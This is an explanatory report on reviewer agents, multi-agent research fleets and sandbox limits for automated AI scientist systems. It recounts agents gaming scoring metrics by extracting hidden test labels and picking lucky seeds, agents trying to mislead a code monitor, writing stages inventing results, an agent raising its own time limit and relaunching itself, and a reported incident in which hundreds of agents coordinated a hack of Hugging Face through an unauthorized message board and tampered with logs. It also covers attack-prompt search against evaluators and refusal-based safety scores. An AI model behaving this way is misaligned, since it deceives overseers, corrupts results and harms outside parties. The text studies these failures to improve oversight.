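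Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying, but the result doesn't require an intention to deceive. The prompt asked for a puzzle involving certain skills, and a programmer given the same request might well list those skills in a comment. The labeler was supposed to test the claim but repeated it instead. The researchers fixed this by giving the labeler only the code, without comments, so it had to base its label on what the program did.

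The second system, Rainbow Teaming, searches for many different prompts that make a target language model respond unsafely, so that developers can fix these weaknesses. An evaluator model estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and the search kept and modified the prompts with the highest scores.

Some of the prompts that the search found were so unlike ordinary text that they confused both models. The evaluator then classified safe responses as unsafe, and the search favored the prompts that caused this mistake, so the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers replaced the evaluator's score with a judge that compares candidates, which proved harder to fool. This is probably because a strange prompt can push a single score to an extreme, but in a comparison the harmless response to that prompt has to seem more unsafe than another response shown to the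 judge.

A search can exploit a judge even if the judge is rarely wrong. Suppose a reviewer accepts only 2% of faulty submissions. One faulty submission will probably fail. If the system tries 200 faulty variants and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%

The more attempts an author agent gets, the less useful the reviewer's average accuracy is for judging the work that finally passes. The AI Scientist would have this problem if it used its reviewer's scores to guide later ideas.

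A research agent trained on an automated reviewer's scores could learn whichever habits that reviewer overrates. Dharna and colleagues recount a similar case, in which a team at OpenAI trained a GPT model to produce text that a second model would score as positive. Stories about weddings got especially high scores, and eventually the model steered every story toward a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

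Comparisons don't fully solve the problem either. Google's co-scientist already ranks hypotheses in pairs, which should make its tournament harder to exploit than a single score. But one hypothesis will always rank highest, even if they all contain the same mistake or the judge consistently favors a certain style of argument, and its Elo rating won't reveal the flaw.

### SafeScientist: reviewers designed for safety

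Most of the reviewers described so far mainly assess quality. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI scientist system with four safeguards against harm. The first screens the user's request. The second follows the agents' discussion and corrects unethical suggestions. The third checks how the agents use simulated laboratory tools. The fourth reviews the ethics of each paper the system writes before the system releases it.

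To test these safeguards, Zhu and colleagues created SciSafetyBench, which contains 240 risky research tasks, 40 in each of six fields: physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine. The tasks are also divided equally among four sources of risk: an openly malicious request, a hidden harmful purpose, an accidental harmful result, and a hazard in the work itself. A second part covers 30 laboratory tools and 120 situations in which they could be used dangerously. Language models helped write both parts, and human experts checked them.

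The main experiment used 20 of the biology tasks and left out the experimental stage. GPT-4o scored the safety of each result on a scale up to 5, and any task that a system refused automatically received a 5.

| System | Tasks refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 0% | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without request screening | 0% | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with request screening | 90% | 4.83 |

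The high score in the last row comes almost entirely from refusals. Eighteen of the 20 tasks received an automatic 5, so the remaining two must have averaged:

(20 × 4.83 − 18 × 5) / 2 = 3.3

This score is the same as the one without screening, so although screening stopped most of the tasks, it did not make the accepted research safer. The paper's headline claim of a 35% improvement in safety matches the version that refused nothing, since 3.30 is about 35% higher than 2.45. That result is more meaningful because the other safeguards had to improve the work itself.

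In half of the benchmark's tasks, the user has no harmful purpose, and the danger lies in an accident or in the work itself. Refusing a dangerous request is often correct, but it doesn't help a scientist who studies an infectious disease to do so safely. The experiment included no harmless tasks, so it doesn't show how often the screening would block ordinary research. The claim that quality did not suffer is also poorly supported for the version with screening, since only two papers were left to judge.

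The request screening was less reliable when the researchers disguised the requests. Across the original wording and seven kinds of disguise, it rejected an average of 78.7% of the tasks, compared with 30.1% for GPT-4o alone. Its rejection rate ranged from about 54% to 100% depending on the disguise.

Under ordinary instructions, the tool safeguard raised the share of tool uses that followed the safety rules from 43.3% to only 50%. It made a much larger difference when a malicious instructor tried to persuade the agents to work dangerously, raising the share from 5.8% to 47.5%. In both cases, about half of the tool uses still broke the rules with the safeguard in place.

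Zhu and colleagues also tried placing a safety agent at different points in the discussion. Averaged over the six fields, the safety score was about 2.7 both with and without a safety agent in the group discussion. It rose to 4.0 when the safety agent worked directly with the agent that wrote the final summary. The caption of the table with these scores describes each value as "a placeholder", so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. If the result holds, it would suggest that a critic has more influence close to the final decision than in the group discussion.

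The scoring method is another weakness. GPT-4o both ran SafeScientist's agents and graded their safety, and the researchers designed the grading prompt along the same lines as the system's own ethics reviewer. That reviewer raised the ethics scores of draft papers by 44.4%. Some of the increase may be real, but a reviewer tends to improve a paper on the points that a similar grader looks for.

### When a second agent adds information

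A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a second reviewer had the same 0.52 false positive rate as the Automated Reviewer. About 15 of the 56 weak papers in the earlier example would pass both reviewers if their errors were independent, compared with 29 if they made the same mistakes. The Automated Reviewer's five reviews come from one model, so combining them reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently.

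Results from Zhu and colleagues show how far two reviewers can overlap. Their request screening combines LLaMA-Guard, a safety model, with a separate checker, and it rejects anything that either one flags. When the requests had no disguise, the rejection rates correspond to these counts for the 240 tasks:

| | Tasks missed |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-Guard | 50 |
| Separate checker | 38 |
| Both, if their errors were independent | 8 |
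| Both, in the actual test | 32 |

LLaMA-Guard caught only six of the 38 tasks that the other checker missed. Some of the shared misses may have been reasonable, because many of the tasks had a legitimate purpose. Still, if the checkers' errors had been independent, we would expect only a quarter as many shared misses. The combination worked better against some of the disguises because the two checkers had different weaknesses there. Using a different model can therefore help a lot or very little, and developers need to measure how often the checkers miss the same tasks on the kind of work they want to check.

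Access to raw evidence can matter more than the choice of model. The ACES researchers fixed their labeler by changing its input, and the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested improved from 51% to 74% accuracy when it received the logs and code as well as the paper. The harness should supply this evidence directly, because if the author agent chooses which files to pass on, the reviewer still depends on that agent's account of what happened.

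| Reviewer | Model | What it reads | What its verdict affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer (2026) | o4-mini, while other models write the code and the paper | The finished PDF | Whether the paper passes, and possibly later ideas |
| Co-scientist's reflection agent | Gemini, like the other agents | Hypotheses, literature and databases | What the other agents revise |
| Virtual Lab's critic | Users can assign different models | The discussion in the meeting | What the other agents say and decide next |
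| SafeScientist's request screening | LLaMA-Guard and a separate checker, while GPT-4o runs the agents | The user's request | Whether the project starts |

The last column shows where an author agent could learn to satisfy its reviewer. A research system has to act on criticism to improve, so cutting off the reviewer's feedback entirely would defeat its purpose. Developers could instead keep a second reviewer whose verdicts never reach the author agents and never influence which work the system keeps. If the first reviewer's scores rose over several months while the second's stayed flat, the author agents would probably be getting better at pleasing the first reviewer. Researchers already use test sets this way, and a test set stops being a reliable check if they consult it too often.

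SafeScientist's request screening comes closest to independence because it uses separate checkers, examines the original request and gives the research agents no score to optimize. But it runs only at the start of the project, so it can't detect a hazard that appears later.

Laboratory experiments provide information that doesn't depend on any model's evaluation. In 2025, Google's co-scientist ranked drugs that nobody had yet tested against acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts chose three of the top-ranked drugs for laboratory testing, and only one, KIRA6, reduced the survival of the cancer cells.

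## Does running many research agents together add new risks?

In a research fleet, several agents work on the same problem at once and read one another's notes, code and results as they go, whereas a reviewer agent usually criticizes work that another agent has finished. People disagree about whether fleets create new risks or just more of the old ones.

One view is that a group of agents fails in the same ways as a single agent, only more often. If an agent invents a result in 2% of its runs, then in 100 runs about two of them will contain an invented result, and developers can predict this by testing one agent carefully. Another view is that interaction between agents produces failures that no test of a single agent would reveal. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee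 a safe collection of agents". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) similarly claims that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures.

The answer affects what developers have to test. If the multiplication view is right, they can measure how often one agent fails and scale that rate to the size of the fleet. Under the interaction view, they have to test the whole fleet, including the channels its agents use to communicate, and repeat the test when those channels change.

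An experimenter could compare the two views by running the same agents on the same computing budget, with and without a shared channel. If each agent fails equally often in both cases, the multiplication view is enough to explain the failures. The channel could also make failures rarer, because agents sometimes catch each other's mistakes, as they did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Four ways agents could fail together

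When research agents work together, one agent can make an error that the others treat as fact. Suppose an agent preparing data from a drug experiment mislabels milligram doses as micrograms. A second agent fits a curve to the data and concludes that the drug works at a thousandth of the true dose. A third then writes that the drug is unusually potent. The second and third agents did their jobs correctly, but neither saw the original laboratory sheet. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure.

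Agents can also conform to one another. For example, three agents might each examine whether a gene is linked to a disease. The third correctly finds no link, but dismisses its result as noise after reading the other two reports, which did find one. A person who sees all three agree will probably be more confident than the evidence justifies.

Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake without exchanging any messages. Five agents might separately analyze a cancer trial and all leave out the patients who quit because they felt too ill, which would make the drug look better than it is. This fits the multiplication view well, since a test of one agent could reveal the mistake. The danger is that someone will treat the five matching analyses as independent confirmations.

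Finally, agents can spread shortcuts through a shared memory. Suppose a fleet of agents is training programs to find tumors in medical scans, and most of the scans with tumors came from one hospital's machine. One agent discovers that a program can score well by recognizing the machine, and posts the program's code and score. Other agents look for high-scoring code to build on, so they copy it, perhaps without noticing why it scores well. A test of single agents would measure how often an agent discovers such a shortcut, but not how often it copies a high-scoring one that another agent posted.

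Sharing could greatly increase the number of agents that use a shortcut, even if discoveries are rare. Suppose each of nine agents has a 10% chance of finding a certain shortcut. If they work separately, an average of 0.9 agents will use it. If they share everything and always copy what scores well, all nine will use the shortcut once one finds it. The chance that at least one agent finds it is 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%, so an average of 5.5 agents will use it.

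### An error that passes through five handoffs

Each agent in a chain can catch some of the errors it receives, but this helps less if the agents miss the same ones.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An error enters a project at the start and passes through five handoffs. At each handoff, the receiving agent has a 30% chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that the error survives all five is:

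0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%

If the checks are fully correlated, any error that gets past the first agent also gets past the other four. The chance that an error survives all five checks is then still 30%, about 120 times as high as it would be if the checks were independent.

Real fleets probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose every agent misses the same 10% of errors, and the agents check the other 90% independently. If each agent still misses 30% of all errors on average, it has about a 22% chance of missing any one of the others.

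| Handoffs | Independent checks | Shared blind spot for 10% of errors | Fully correlated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.0% | 30% |

When the agents share a blind spot, the fourth and fifth checks catch few additional errors, because almost every error left after the third is one that none of the agents can detect. Replacing one of the five agents with a different kind of check, such as a person or a laboratory test, would help much more. If that check also missed 30% of errors, but independently of the agents, only about 3% of errors would survive.

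*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that classical results about combining judgments assume independent errors, but language-model agents often share training data and fail in the same way.

The actual miss rate may also be higher than 30%. An agent whose task is to plot a curve has little reason to question the units, and an error that nobody checks for will always get through. Reviewer agents that accept an author agent's description of its own work have the same weakness.

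Longer chains of agents also create more chances for errors. If each of five agents independently introduces an undetected error 5% of the time, about 23% of projects will contain at least one. This is the simplest case of the multiplication view, and it requires no unusual group behavior.

The most serious errors are those that both the agents and the human researchers miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in the use of agents to research AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. It argues that much of this work is hard to supervise, so agents could produce a convincing safety case with an undetected systematic error, and everyone would then be confident in an unsafe system.

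### The same model alone and in a group

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares groups of agents with single agents on 12 business and software tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did the tasks both as a single agent and as a group of agents with different roles. Ten tasks required a consulting proposal and drew on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were to build a news recommender and a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

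The groups did better on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting proposals, a language model scored ethics from 1 to 7 using rules adapted from Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude. The single agents scored 2.92 points higher than the groups. Refusals earned perfect ethics scores and were more common among single agents, but excluding them still left a gap of 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which setup had produced each proposal also considered the groups' proposals less ethical.

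The transcripts suggest two reasons. A manager agent split each task into parts, and agents with narrow parts, such as a financial projection, didn't consider ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but the other agents ignored them and then stopped including them. In one run of the news task, an agent came up with a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

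A research fleet could lose a safety rule in the same way. Its lead agent might have instructions to keep patient records on the hospital's computers but omit that rule when it assigns the data cleaning to another agent. The second agent could then upload the records to an outside service without breaking any instruction it had received.

However, the size of the gap depended on the model and the task. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated how far the groups fell below single agents on an ethics scale from 0 to 1:

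| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in a group, but the gap between the two settings stayed the same. There was also little or no gap in most scenarios with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. This is only weak evidence that groups of those models are safe, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

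These results count against a simple version of the multiplication view, because the same model behaved differently in a group. They also count against the idea that groups are inherently less safe, because a newer model nearly closed the gap between groups and single agents in two of three settings. Developers would have had trouble predicting which two from tests of single agents. However, the tasks were designed to set profit against ethics, and a typical research project may not have such a strong conflict.

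### Anthropic's nine-agent fleet

In April 2026, Anthropic described a fleet that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap the strong model recovered:

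(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

The fleet had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox but posted findings to a shared forum and copies of its code to a shared store. Within five days, they recovered 0.97 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences, using 800 agent-hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The comparison favors the agents, which were free to invent new methods, but the difference is still very large.

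The agents also gamed the measure in four ways:

- They found patterns in the data that gave away answers. On math problems, for example, the most frequent answer was often correct.
- They tried many random seeds (the starting values for training), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.
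- On coding problems, they ran the proposed solutions to see which worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels or the strong model's judgment.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers used the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to game, and checked two of the resulting methods on other data. The best method also worked on math and coding, while the other worked only on math. A third method produced no clear improvement when they tried it with Anthropic's production training system.

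One agent could have carried out any of these tricks alone, so the list by itself supports the multiplication view. The forum matters if it let one agent's trick spread to the other eight. Wen and colleagues don't say whether this happened or whether several agents found the same tricks independently. The dates of the forum posts and code copies could help answer this by showing whether an agent had access to another's trick before using it.

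### Anthropic's five-agent teams

A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten kinds of unwanted model behavior, including sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. The agents had up to 48 hours to invent training methods that would reduce their assigned behavior in small models. They shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard with links to the code.

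The best methods reduced all ten behaviors, including on tests the agents had not seen. In the seven areas where human researchers had proposed ideas, the best agent method beat the best human one. But the human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each behavior and improved them as they went.

The researchers made this setup harder to game. The agents submitted a trained model to a separate evaluator and never saw the test examples, so they couldn't recover labels by changing individual predictions. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to approve the code before each training run.

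A later check of the agents' records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise its score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases used training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard.

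Running many agents together makes it more likely that at least one will cheat, even if the rate of cheating is low. If 2.4% of methods involve cheating and the cases are independent, a single agent that tries 30 methods has about a 52% chance of cheating at least once. For five agents that try 150 methods between them, the chance of at least one case is about 97%. Each agent is no more likely to cheat than before, but developers should expect some cheating in almost every such project.

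The true rate could be higher than 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which cases were confirmed, and the same model powered the research agents, so it may have missed some of the same problems they did. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a test of the forum's effect on research quality, a sycophancy team without the forum closed 17.1% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while a team with it closed 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain the difference. Repeating this experiment and comparing cheating rates with and without the forum would be one of the best available tests of the interaction view.

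### Why did the agents choose the same methods?

In both Anthropic experiments, agents tended to settle on similar ideas. In April, agents given no particular starting point soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own outputs. In August, 98% of the methods targeting sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those targeting power seeking trained it on preferences between pairs of answers.

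This convergence could be conformity, since the agents could read one another's posts, but there are simpler explanations. The agents ran on the same model, which may be biased toward certain ideas. The August teams also read the same literature survey, and Chen and colleagues think the dominant published methods drove the convergence. The agents may also have adopted an approach because it worked. On two of the ten behaviors, they switched to a different type of training once it performed better, which suggests they were responding to results.

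The two experiments had conflicting results on whether variety helps. In the April experiment, giving each agent a different research direction prevented the convergence and led to faster progress and a better final score. In the August one, giving five agents different ideas that came from human researchers did not improve their results. The tasks and models were different, so both findings could be correct.

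Convergence is a safety problem because agreement stops being good evidence. If 98% of the methods for a problem rely on the same kind of training data, a hidden flaw in that data could affect almost all of them. A developer who chose a backup from the same leaderboard would probably get a method with the same flaw.

### AgentRxiv: laboratories that read each other's papers

The agents in Anthropic's fleets shared notes and code. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) instead gave agents an archive of finished papers, modeled on the servers where scientists post work before peer review. The agents worked in laboratories, each a copy of Agent Laboratory, one of the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested for hidden flaws. The laboratories looked for prompting methods that improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Each wrote 40 papers, consulting earlier papers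 in the archive.

| Setup | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with no new method | 70.2% |
| One laboratory without access to earlier papers | 73.8% |
| One laboratory with access to its earlier papers | 78.2% |
| Three laboratories sharing papers | 79.8% |

Access to earlier papers seems to have helped considerably. The benefit of adding more laboratories is less certain, since the last two rows differ by only eight problems out of 500, and the three laboratories wrote 120 papers while the single laboratory wrote 40. The three together also cost about three times as much.

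Some of the papers contained results that did not match the experiments. The system's code repair step sometimes deleted the central part of a method to remove an error. In other cases, the code printed realistic accuracy figures without running the research that should have produced them, or the writing stage made up numbers after an experiment failed. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that scoring draft reports made this worse, because a report with better results was more likely to win.

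One recurring failure shows how an error can pass between stages. The planning agents sometimes proposed a method that depended on adjusting a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Some OpenAI models don't allow this setting, so the experiment's code failed. The system removed the setting to make the code run, but the final paper described the original plan as if it had worked.

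Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy figure. But papers became available to the other laboratories as soon as an agent submitted them, so false results could have influenced new work before a person saw them. The researchers list the spread of errors as a risk but don't report how many papers relied on false results.

The math test probably limited the damage. A laboratory that adopted an invented method would have to run it on the same 500 problems, and a sound experiment would show no improvement. In research without a quick test, such as a search for the causes of a disease, a false paper could remain influential for much longer.

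### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these research fleets. It is a useful comparison because the agents shared findings while trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, as Anthropic's research agents did. However, it happened during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, so it is weak evidence of how often scientific agents would misbehave.

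METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. noze's summary of METR's findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that the agents were apparently trying to learn how the scorer worked.

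Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was one of the three investigators. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheats, sometimes trying to tamper with logs.

The incident supports the interaction view more strongly than the evidence from research fleets does. A test of one agent in a sealed sandbox could have measured its willingness to cheat, but not what it would do after finding a message board where hundreds of other agents were already working on the problem. But about 500 of the agents did not take part, so contact with the group did not lead every agent to join.

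There was no comparison group of agents without the board, so we don't know how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, and according to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. If agents can falsify their own records, an auditor will have trouble telling which agent influenced which.

The incident makes the assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* less reassuring. Published in February 2026, five months before the attack, the report warned that errors can pass between agents and that agents built on the same model can fail together, but it described the evidence for such failures in deployed systems as "limited". That description may still be narrowly accurate, because the agents were part of an internal test and not a deployed product, but the harm reached an outside company.

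By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was describing the stability of multi-agent systems as a separate concern that needs its own methods and tools. Those methods should include testing what happens when the separation between agents fails. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, so a developer relying on that would have had no reason to test them as a group.

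## Are sandboxes, hard limits and human checkpoints enough?

A developer can restrict what agents are able to do even if she can't predict their behavior. She needs to make sure that their code can't exceed the time, storage and network access she has allowed, and that a person approves any step a program can't police. She can do this without knowing why a model edits a time limit or whether agents behave worse in groups.

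Sakana AI proposed sandboxing as a remedy in the launch post that described the script and timeout edits. In 2024, Lu and colleagues recommended running The AI Scientist in a container (a sealed-off environment on a shared computer), blocking its internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and limiting its storage.

### A safeguard for each behavior in the 2024 runs

The engineering position is strongest when applied to the 2024 incidents. Only the multiplying processes and the terabyte of checkpoints caused any reported damage, and both used up resources that a computer can limit. The timeout edits and the unfamiliar libraries could have caused harm in other circumstances, but simple limits exist for these too.

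| Behavior | Safeguard outside the agent's reach | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The script relaunched itself | A cap on the number of processes | New copies fail to start once they hit the cap |
| Edits raised the time limit | A timeout in the harness, in a folder the agent can't write to | The run stops at the original limit |
| The script saved a checkpoint at every step | A storage quota | The script fails with an error when the quota is full |
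| The script imported unfamiliar libraries | A list of approved libraries, and no internet access for the experiment | Libraries that aren't on the list are unavailable |

By default, Docker, a widely used container program, doesn't limit how many processes a container can run or how much memory it can use, so the operator has to set those limits. The harness should also stop the whole container at the timeout, not just the first copy of the script.

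Ordinary research would have fit well within these limits. A 10-gigabyte quota could hold about 2,100 checkpoints of the small diffusion network from the earlier storage example. The system queries Semantic Scholar before and after its experiments, so the experiments could have run without network access once the datasets were on the machine.

An engineer can test these limits without an AI by writing a short script that copies itself or fills the disk and checking that the sandbox stops it. If the harness records every attempt it blocks, developers can count the attempts, a figure that is missing for the 2024 runs.

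### How later systems set their limits

Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, describe a system from the Australian company Explore Science that runs psychology experiments on people. More than 50 agents plan a study, set up online recruitment, analyze the data and write the paper. Some statistical models take a long time to fit, and a short fixed timeout would cut them off. The coding agent therefore sets its own timeout, but only up to a ceiling:

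time allowed = min(agent's timeout, ceiling)

An agent that needs more time may raise its timeout up to the ceiling, and attempts to raise it further have no effect. This design would have avoided much of the 2024 debate about The AI Scientist.

The system also enforces a hard storage limit and checks every library and its dependencies before installing them. It compares each package against lists of allowed and banned packages and checks its popularity, publisher and release history. It also checks for typosquatting, in which an attacker gives a malicious package a name very close to a popular one, such as "nunpy" for "numpy".

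Wehr and colleagues don't report how often any of these measures blocked something. They also install libraries in isolated virtual environments. A Python virtual environment normally keeps one project's libraries separate from another's, but it doesn't stop code from reading files or using the network, so it can't replace a sandbox.

CodeScientist, built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), limits both the time and the money its experiments can use. In *CODESCIENTIST*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used it to study language-model agents in virtual environments. The system combines ideas from recent papers with tested pieces of code, then writes, runs and debugs experiments. It runs the generated code in a sandbox. Many experiments call commercial language models, so a separate program intercepts those calls, tracks their cost and enforces a spending limit.

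*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for ways to speed up programs and improve models. It stops when it has used up its allotted runs or time.

| System | Limit on one run or branch | Limit on the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-based | 2 hours | The settings add up to 40 or 50 hours per idea |
| Wehr and colleagues' system | The coding agent's timeout, up to a ceiling | A preset number of repair rounds |
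| CodeScientist | 90 minutes and $1 of model use | 6 hours, $10 and 25 debugging rounds |
| AIM | An equal share of the runs for each branch | 6 to 24 hours and 60 to 300 runs, depending on the task |

An overall limit is necessary because limits on individual steps can still allow a long run. In CodeScientist, 25 debugging rounds of 90 minutes each would take 37.5 hours, but the six-hour limit leaves time for only four full-length rounds.

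Jansen and colleagues made 250 attempts in their main experiment, with limits that capped the total at $2,500 and 1,500 hours. The average attempt cost $4.23 and took 131 minutes, for a total of about $1,060 and 546 hours. No attempt ended because it reached the $10 per-attempt limit.

### CodeScientist kept to its budget, but most of its findings failed

The 250 attempts covered 50 ideas, with five attempts at each. The findings then went through three rounds of selection:

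| Stage | Ideas or findings left |
|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 50 |
| Flagged by the system as interesting | 19 |
| Accepted by outside reviewers who read the papers | 13 |
| Accepted after a code review and an attempt to replicate the result | 6 |

Three outside researchers who had published in the field reviewed the findings. A finding passed if at least two of them considered it minimally sound and at least slightly new. One of the developers then read the code and logs and repeated the experiments with more data. This check eliminated seven of the 13 findings that had passed the review.

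In three of the seven, the effect disappeared when the developer used a larger sample. According to another paper, an agent performed better when it built and verified a graph of its surroundings. The code built the graph, but the agent never used it and chose its actions at random.

A program like this could finish on time, use little disk space and stay inside its sandbox, so a timeout or storage quota can't detect it. Reading the code can reveal the fault, but it takes a lot of work. Jansen and colleagues note that the fault may be only a line or two in a long program, and that they may have missed some faults themselves.

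AIM tries to automate this kind of check. Its Solution Auditor examines the original idea, the code, the reported score and the record of the run. It looks for trivial results, code that doesn't do the assigned task, code that doesn't follow the idea, and reward hacking. If the only fault is that the code doesn't follow the idea, the auditor rewrites the idea to describe what the code did. If it finds any of the other three faults, the system discards the result and draws no lessons from it, but the run still counts against the budget.

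Suppose the idea is to speed up a sorting program by rearranging its memory, but the agent gets the speedup from an unrelated change. Without the auditor, the system would attribute the speedup to the memory idea and might use the rest of its budget testing variations of it.

Choi and colleagues tested the auditor's contribution on Flash Attention, a task to speed up a central calculation in language models. AIM scored 90.5 with the auditor and 87.6 without it, even though the version without the auditor could receive credit for invalid solutions because its final score didn't account for the auditor's warnings. Discarding bad results therefore seems to have helped the search more than it hurt. But the comparison covers only one task and doesn't show how many cheats the auditor caught or missed. The system's agents also run mainly on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the auditor may overlook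 the same problems as the agents it checks.

### What people decided in the Virtual Lab

In the Virtual Lab, people gave the principal investigator agent its problem and told the agents to avoid ideas that would be too expensive to test in a real laboratory. According to Stanford University, the agents listed the software tools they wanted, and James Zou's group built them into the system. John Pak's team at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub then made and tested the proposed nanobodies.

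The human share is about 1% whether estimated by text written or by how often people intervene, but neither estimate measures how important each contribution was. A one-word reply that gives the agents a new tool can matter more than thousands of words of discussion.

A more useful record would list the decisions that changed the project's course and show who made each one. By that measure, people in the Virtual Lab had much more control than the 1% figure suggests, because they chose the goal, controlled the tools and decided which molecules to make. The tool requests are particularly important for safety. Giving the agents a protein modeling program is fairly harmless, but giving them access to an ordering system would let them act outside the computer.

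People also chose the papers CodeScientist drew on, prepared its reusable code, selected the ideas, wrote a few sentences of advice on each and checked the results. In an early trial without human input, only two of 100 ideas led to findings that passed the developers' review, compared with six of 50 in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the ideas were different and the counts are small. When Jansen and colleagues reran the same 50 ideas without the written advice, they obtained four of the six findings.

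A reviewer's expertise can matter more than a general willingness to check. Ai2 tested another of its systems, AutoDiscovery, with researchers at Providence, a US health care provider. Without expert input, the system could produce hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. A reviewer without medical training might well have approved them.

### Checkpoints before a step that nobody can undo

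The system that Wehr and colleagues describe could have launched its psychology study by itself with a single command to the recruitment site Prolific, but the researchers kept this step for themselves. An ethics committee approved the research, and a person checked the study's settings and launched it for 288 participants. Two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout data collection.

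This was a good place for a checkpoint. A mistake would have wasted some computing time before the launch, but afterward it could have affected hundreds of people and wasted about $4,500 in payments, roughly 40 times the average computing cost of a study. A person could also read the main settings, which were the sample size and the age and vision requirements, in a few minutes.

The ICLR workshop test of The AI Scientist also involved human decisions about a step that affected other people. Lu and colleagues obtained permission from the conference's leadership, the workshop's organizers and the ethics board of the University of British Columbia. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

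One of the three submitted papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organizers said they would probably have accepted it. The other two fell short of acceptance at the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The team's own reviewers agreed that one paper was good enough for the workshop, but thought none of the three met the main conference's standard.

Before the review began, Lu and colleagues decided to withdraw every AI-generated paper, whatever its scores. They didn't want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it. Deciding in advance made it easier to keep to the plan, because a team that decides after seeing a successful result has a strong reason to find an exception.

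The team manually filtered the outputs for relevance, code and formatting, but not for safety, which was reasonable for small machine learning experiments. Still, the example shows that a human checkpoint covers only what people check for.

### What scientists want to keep under human control

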